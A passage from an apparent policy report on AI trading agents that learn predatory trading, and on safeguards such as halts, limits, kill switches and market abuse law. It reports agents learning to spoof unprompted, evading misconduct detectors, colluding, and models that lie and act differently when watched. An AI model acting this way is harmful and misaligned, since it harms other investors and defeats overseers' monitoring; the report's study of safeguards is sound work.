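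| Path-specific objective | No | Yes | Needs a realistic simulator, and accidental harm remains |
| Short horizon with approval | Only if the gain comes in a later step | Only if the gain comes in a later step | Paper profits can reward pushing the price |
| Side-effect penalty | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough | Also discourages calming trades |
| Misconduct detector | Only if it recognizes the behaviour | Only if it recognizes the behaviour | The agent can learn to evade it |
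| Rule book | Only if the rules cover it and the agent obeys | Only if the rules cover it and the agent obeys | Much predatory trading is legal |
| Incomplete objective | Only if the supervisor objects | Only if the supervisor objects | The supervisor may not understand the trade |

For an agent trained in a simulator, the most promising combination is a path-specific objective that holds other funds' forced sales at their default and a charge somewhat above the victim's loss. The objective would remove the gain of 48, and the charge would remove the gain of 32. The agent could still profit from forecasting prices or buying from a forced seller. Both measures depend on how well the simulator represents leveraged funds, and both require a firm to give up money that its rivals can still earn.

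## Trading halts, position limits and legal liability

When a rule binds every firm, a firm doesn't lose business to rivals by being careful. Limits built into an exchange's or a broker's software also work regardless of what an agent has learned. Exchanges and regulators designed most of these limits before AI, to deal with panics, faulty programs and human manipulators, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

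### Trading halts

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically after a large price move. US exchanges pause the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Halts mainly make rivals less likely to leave an opportunity to profit from the instability in place, because buyers have time to find out whether any news justifies the fall. In the 2010 flash crash, the price of E-mini futures steadied after a pause of only five seconds.

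Brunnermeier and Pedersen model a halt as a single auction. Trading stops, all the long-term investors learn of the sale, and everyone then trades at one price. In their earlier example with one predator, the halt reduced the price overshoot from 10 to 2 but left the victim no better off. In the auction, each of n predators buys only (n − 1)/n of the shares it still has room for, because a larger order would raise the auction price.

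The table applies their formulas to the earlier markets in which a third of the large traders are in distress and have 5.33 shares to sell between them. A secret sale would raise 604.4.

| Predators | Lowest price, continuous trading | Lowest price, auction | Victims' proceeds, continuous trading | Victims' proceeds, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, competing | 110.00 | 112.00 | 598.2 | 597.3 |
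| 6, competing | 112.50 | 112.89 | 603.8 | 602.1 |
| 18, competing | 113.08 | 113.19 | 605.1 | 603.7 |
| 2, colluding | 100.00 | 110.67 | 576.0 | 590.2 |

The auction helps the victims only when the predators collude. When the predators compete, it leaves the victims slightly worse off, because they sell everything at the lowest price, but it still protects other funds. In the first row, a fund that would fail at a price of 111 survives the auction but not continuous trading.

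The model favors halts by assuming that every long-term investor takes part in the auction. A real halt may be too short for a pension fund to decide whether to take part. Margin calls also continue during a halt, so a fund that cannot sell its halted shares may sell other assets and spread the instability to another market.

Traders who fear that a halt will trap them may sell sooner, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows how it can arise even when everyone is rational. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot adjust their positions during a halt, so they sell shares beforehand to reduce their borrowing. Their selling lowers the price and makes it more volatile near the level that triggers the halt.

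China's experience fits this account. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had reason to hurry. In March 2020 the US market hit its 7% limit on four days but never reached the next limit, at 13%. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, although its members included the exchanges that run the halts. The magnet effect therefore seems to depend heavily on where the limits are set.

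Brunnermeier argues that AI traders could exploit trading halts by strengthening the magnet effect, triggering a halt to shut out rivals, or taking positions that profit when trading reopens. He gives no example of this happening, but the incentive is clear. A halt level is much like the price that triggers a fund's margin call, except that it is public. When the price is just above that level, a small sale can have a large effect by triggering the halt.

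### Frequent auctions and short-selling rules

An exchange could also replace continuous trading with frequent auctions throughout the day. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed holding one every tenth of a second or so, mainly to stop firms competing on speed. Brunnermeier recommends frequent auctions because, along with random auction times and less detailed public data, they would make it harder for colluding agents to see which of them had stopped colluding and to retaliate quickly.

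Less detailed data would weaken collusion sustained by punishment. It might have little effect on the other mechanism that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found, in which agents learn from noisy results to trade too cautiously, and could even strengthen it.

Frequent auctions are also a weak defence against a predator that causes a forced sale. In the example where selling 6 shares brings down a healthy fund, the predator could sell one share in each of six auctions, at prices from 115 down to 110. The fund would then sell its 8 shares in a single auction, at 102. The predator could then buy back one share at a time at 103 to 108 and gain 42, compared with 48 in continuous trading. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's auction was a stronger defence because all the trading happened at once.

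In a "bear raid", a group of traders sells a stock short to trigger margin calls for investors who bought it with borrowed money. In the 1930s the US adopted the up-tick rule, which banned short sales while the price was falling, to prevent such raids. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped the rule in 2007 and brought back a weaker version in 2010, which applies only after a stock has fallen 10% in a day.

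Such a rule limits how much a predator can sell. If the predator in the two-trader example owned only 3 shares and could not sell short, it would gain 19.5 instead of 32. A predator that already owned 8 shares could trade as before.

### Limits on positions, losses and borrowing

A limit on how much an agent may sell is meant to stop it from causing or deepening instability cheaply. With a limit of 5 shares, the predator can't bring down the healthy fund alone, because doing so requires selling 6. But an agent that sells 5 shares alongside a victim who must sell anyway still gains 27.5, or 86% of what it would gain without a limit. Two agents with a limit of 5 shares each could also bring down the healthy fund together. To prevent that, an exchange or regulator would have to add up the positions of agents that act alike, even when different firms own the agents.

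The law rarely sets position limits in the markets where the argument matters most. The federal limits the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) adopted in 2020 cover 25 futures contracts on physical commodities such as wheat and crude oil. They leave out stock-index and Treasury futures, for which exchanges set their own rules.

Imposing a position limit during a crisis can force traders to sell. In January 1980 New York's Comex exchange capped positions in silver futures and then stopped most new buying. The Hunt brothers, who had borrowed heavily to buy silver, could not meet a margin call that March. The price, which had reached about $50 an ounce in January, fell below $11. A jury later found that the Hunts had conspired to corner the market, so the exchange had good reason to act. But it would have done better to set the limits before they built their position.

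A loss limit can stop an agent before it learns from experience that it can profit from instability. In the earlier example, each push costs $150,000 and is followed by a crisis 3% of the time. If a broker shuts the agent down once it has lost $1 million, seven failed pushes are enough, and about 81% of the time the first seven will all fail. But if the agent makes $200,000 a day from its other trades, a failed push only reduces its profit, and the limit never takes effect.

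A loss limit must also halt the agent's trading without selling off its holdings. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, halting agents that had lost 3% contained the crash, while automatically selling their holdings at the same point made it far worse.

Margin rules that require traders to put up more of their own money make forced sales rarer. Fund A, the leveraged fund from the earlier example, put in 20% of the cost of its shares and got a margin call when the price fell to $94.12. Had it put in 30%, the call would have come at $82.35. Starting from $96, a predator would need to sell about 1.37 million shares to trigger the call, instead of 188,000.

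The timing of a margin increase also matters. Suppose fund A has put in 20%, and its lender raises the minimum from 15% to 18% while the price is $96. The fund is immediately in breach, without anyone having to push the price down. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that futures exchanges can induce predatory trading by tightening margins in this way.

The Bank of England reported in November 2026 that hedge funds' leverage was still high by historical standards. It warned that in a severe crisis their selling could stop markets from working properly and hurt the banks that lend to the funds. In 2025 the Bank had asked for views on minimum haircuts for repo loans against UK government bonds. Higher haircuts would protect funds from predatory trading by humans as well as by AI agents, so the case for them doesn't depend on how likely AI agents are to learn it.

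### Switching off AI trading

If limits fail, a regulator might want to stop the agents altogether. In *Agents of change*, a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on June 30, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Hall argued in 2024 that every trading algorithm should have internal stop limits and a kill switch under human control.

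Switching off one firm's agent is much safer than switching off every firm's. Brunnermeier warns that a general shutdown would interrupt hedges halfway through, set off margin calls and remove most of the market's liquidity, which algorithms mostly supply. A dealer who has sold puts, for example, may rely on software to keep shorting the stock as its price falls. If the software stops, the dealer's losses grow with every further fall. Brunnermeier says that once a market depends on AI traders, a kill switch may be an illusion because using it would do more damage than any regulator could accept.

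One proposal is to prepare a market that can run without AI traders. Slow, simple orders would trade on one venue and fast, AI-dominated orders on another, with the two separated like watertight compartments in a ship. If AI trading broke down, the regulator could switch it off and temporarily let essential business move to the slower venue, where people would have stayed in practice at trading.

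Splitting a market into separate venues makes it less liquid and spreads risk less widely, as Brunnermeier acknowledges. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, if each venue has half of the long-term investors, a sale of a given size moves the price twice as far, and the gain from preying on a forced sale of 8 shares doubles from 32 to 64. Separate venues would help contain a crisis, but they could make predation within the AI venue more profitable.

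Keeping the venues separate would also be difficult. A person can enter orders that an AI agent recommends, and Brunnermeier expects such human-machine "centaurs" to be common. Traders who can use both venues will buy where the price is lower and sell where it is higher. This keeps prices in line but spreads selling from one venue to the other, as arbitrageurs did in the flash crash. If the rules prevented this arbitrage, the same share might trade at $100 on one venue and $108 on the other. The proposal is more persuasive as a backup for essential trading than as a way to stop agents from learning to destabilize the market.

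### Intent and effect in market abuse law

Liability for market manipulation under US law usually depends on what the person intended. The ban on spoofing in futures markets covers orders placed "with the intent to cancel" before they trade, and under the CFTC's guidance, recklessness is not enough. The agency's general antifraud rule does cover reckless conduct, and another ban covers trading that shows reckless disregard for orderly trading during a market's closing period. In securities markets, the SEC must generally prove intent or recklessness to show manipulation under its main antifraud rule.

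Prosecutors have used a program's design as evidence of intent. In 2011, the trader Michael Coscia used software that placed large futures orders and cancelled them almost at once. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys, and a jury convicted Coscia in 2015. If a developer rewards a learning agent only for profit, prosecutors have no such instruction to cite. In Byrd's experiment, the agent learned to spoof without being instructed to.

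European law makes such a case easier to prove. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, and the version the UK kept after Brexit, an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A regulator can fine the firm without proving intent. The regulation specifically covers algorithms that create misleading signals by placing orders "to initiate or exacerbate a trend". Criminal cases in Europe still generally require intent.

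The difference matters most for spoofing. Predatory trading usually involves real sales, so it need not mislead anyone about what the trader is doing.

| What the agent does | US | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Places orders and cancels them to mislead others | Illegal if someone intended it | Illegal if the signal is misleading, whatever anyone intended |
| Sells on a client's confidential order | Usually illegal | Usually illegal |
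| Sells ahead of a forced sale that it predicted from public data | Generally legal | Generally legal |
| Makes real sales to trigger another fund's margin call | Depends on purpose, and courts disagree | Possibly illegal if the price becomes artificial |

### Is predatory trading illegal?

Ordinary predatory trading is mostly legal. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), a US appeals court held that selling large amounts of stock short is not manipulation by itself, even if the price falls. The seller must also have put false information into the market or created a false impression. By that standard, the predator that sells 8 shares alongside its victim has not manipulated the market.

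Causing the forced sale is legally riskier. US securities law bans using a series of trades to move a price in order to induce others to buy or sell, which describes a bear raid well. Another appeals court suggested in *Markowski v. SEC* (2001) that real trades can be manipulative solely because of the trader's purpose.

Investors accused Credit Suisse of conduct close to what worries Hall. The bank had issued notes that gained value in calm markets. The investors alleged that it sold many more of them while knowing that, in a sharp market fall, its own hedging would drive up the price of volatility futures and destroy the notes' value. On February 5, 2018, the notes lost more than 90% of their value. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that these allegations, if true, could amount to manipulation, but it did not decide whether they were true. The investors' case relied on what the bank knew,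 including its experience of earlier falls. A similar claim would be much harder to make if that knowledge existed only in a learning agent's network.

Under European law's test of an "artificial" price, a bear raid might be illegal even without proof of the trader's purpose. But a court would have to decide which prices were artificial. Every large sale lowers the price for a while, so a test that counted all such drops as artificial would also make forced sellers liable.

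### Who answers when nobody intended it

*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) argues that self-learning algorithms can undermine market abuse law because it relies on tests such as intent and causation. An algorithm has no intent that a court can recognize, and its developers may not have foreseen what it would learn. The algorithm is also opaque, so it is hard to prove why it placed an order. It may therefore cause real harm even though no person meets the test for liability.

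Hall said that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one must answer for any harm that comes from the difference between them. This rule works well for a bank, where it is usually clear who approved the model. With a retail agent, responsibility could fall on the customer who set its goal, the broker that carried out its orders or the company that built the language model.

Eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman in June, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). They asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of herding and manipulation by agents with similar training or goals, and whether it needed new powers from Congress (Foster and Sherman, 2026). In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee regarded liability and compensation for agents'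 transactions as unresolved, Business Quarter reported in November. Firms would first need to establish which system had started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was authorized to do.

Brunnermeier suggests attaching liability to outcomes and making the firm prove its innocence, at least for collusion that leaves no messages or readable intent. The same approach to predatory trading would give firms a reason to build the victim's loss into an agent's reward. In the example where the predator brings down a healthy fund, the predator gains 48, and the fund sells its shares for 80 less than they were worth before the raid. If the firm has to repay that loss when caught, the raid is unprofitable if the chance of paying exceeds 60%. But when the predator exploits a sale that would have happened anyway, its gain and the victim's loss are both 32, so even a 90% chance of paying would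 leave an expected profit. Deterring that trade would take a fine on top of the damages.

Liability for outcomes would also punish some honest sellers, because a fund that sells for good reasons can accidentally trigger another fund's margin call. Brunnermeier also considers requiring a person to authorize large trades, but someone who approved them blindly could be blamed for the results without restoring human control over the trading.

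### Duties to test and control algorithms

Regulators can impose safeguards before any harm occurs. EU rules require a firm to test its trading algorithms before using them and to show that they will not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. UK rules have imposed similar duties. In the US, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits.

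On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The account that received the trades had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop the orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million without having to show that anyone meant to disrupt the market.

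These duties are aimed at the lack of any penalty or constraint on the agent for the harm it does. They also close a loophole in laws based on recklessness, since a firm that never tested its agent could otherwise say it did not know what the agent would do. But the tests have to include the conditions the agent exploits. An agent that has learned to trigger margin calls will look harmless on replayed prices or in a simulator without leveraged funds, so a firm could follow the testing rules carefully and still miss the problem.

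Rules for market makers leave another gap. The EU requires firms whose algorithms act as market makers to quote prices for at least half the trading day, but excuses them in exceptional circumstances. A market maker could meet that requirement and still withdraw at the start of a crisis to widen the spread.

The EU's AI Act adds little here, because its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's credit but not trading.

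### Official work in 2026

In January, members of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee said the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were exposing the public to potentially serious harm by taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The members recommended AI-specific stress tests. Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism on April 1 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, writing that the Bank was already studying AI scenarios and would use them in its wider stress testing. The Financial Policy Committee had also asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

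Her letter said that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, but that this could change quickly. By June she was more doubtful about the rules, telling the Sintra forum that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human check every action was probably unrealistic. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a Hong Kong news report, she compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching.

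In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, the Reuters reporter Seers took Breeden's speech as a sign that the Bank might move towards AI-specific rules. Breeden said only that better governance and accountability "may be needed" and proposed no rule. In November the Financial Policy Committee called for safeguards to grow along with agents' authority, according to Business Quarter. The Bank has also contributed to the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, which cover testing and management oversight but are not binding law.

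**Simulated markets.** The Bank is studying possible safeguards with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike. According to a BIS poster, the project also aims to study amplification under stress and test interventions that change the agents' behaviour. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June, and Business Quarter described it as work in progress in late November.

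The comparison with fixed rules should help show whether language models herd more than older programs do. But a test for predatory trading needs to include price impact and forced sellers, and the project descriptions don't mention either.

Breeden suggests in both her letter and her speech that the simulations could explore how agents' objectives might take account of public policy, but she doesn't specify what those objectives should include. Financial stability is harder to measure than profit, and a crude penalty for sharp price moves could discourage trades that would calm the market, as a side-effect penalty does.

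A regulator would also have to check that firms had trained their agents on the approved objective. Brunnermeier suggests that supervisors could vet AI models much as they have vetted banks' own credit-risk models since the international Basel II rules. That precedent is mixed, because banks' models gave widely different capital requirements for similar loans, and regulators later agreed on a minimum of 72.5% of what a standard formula would require. A trading agent may similarly need fixed limits on what it can sell, even after regulators have approved its reward.
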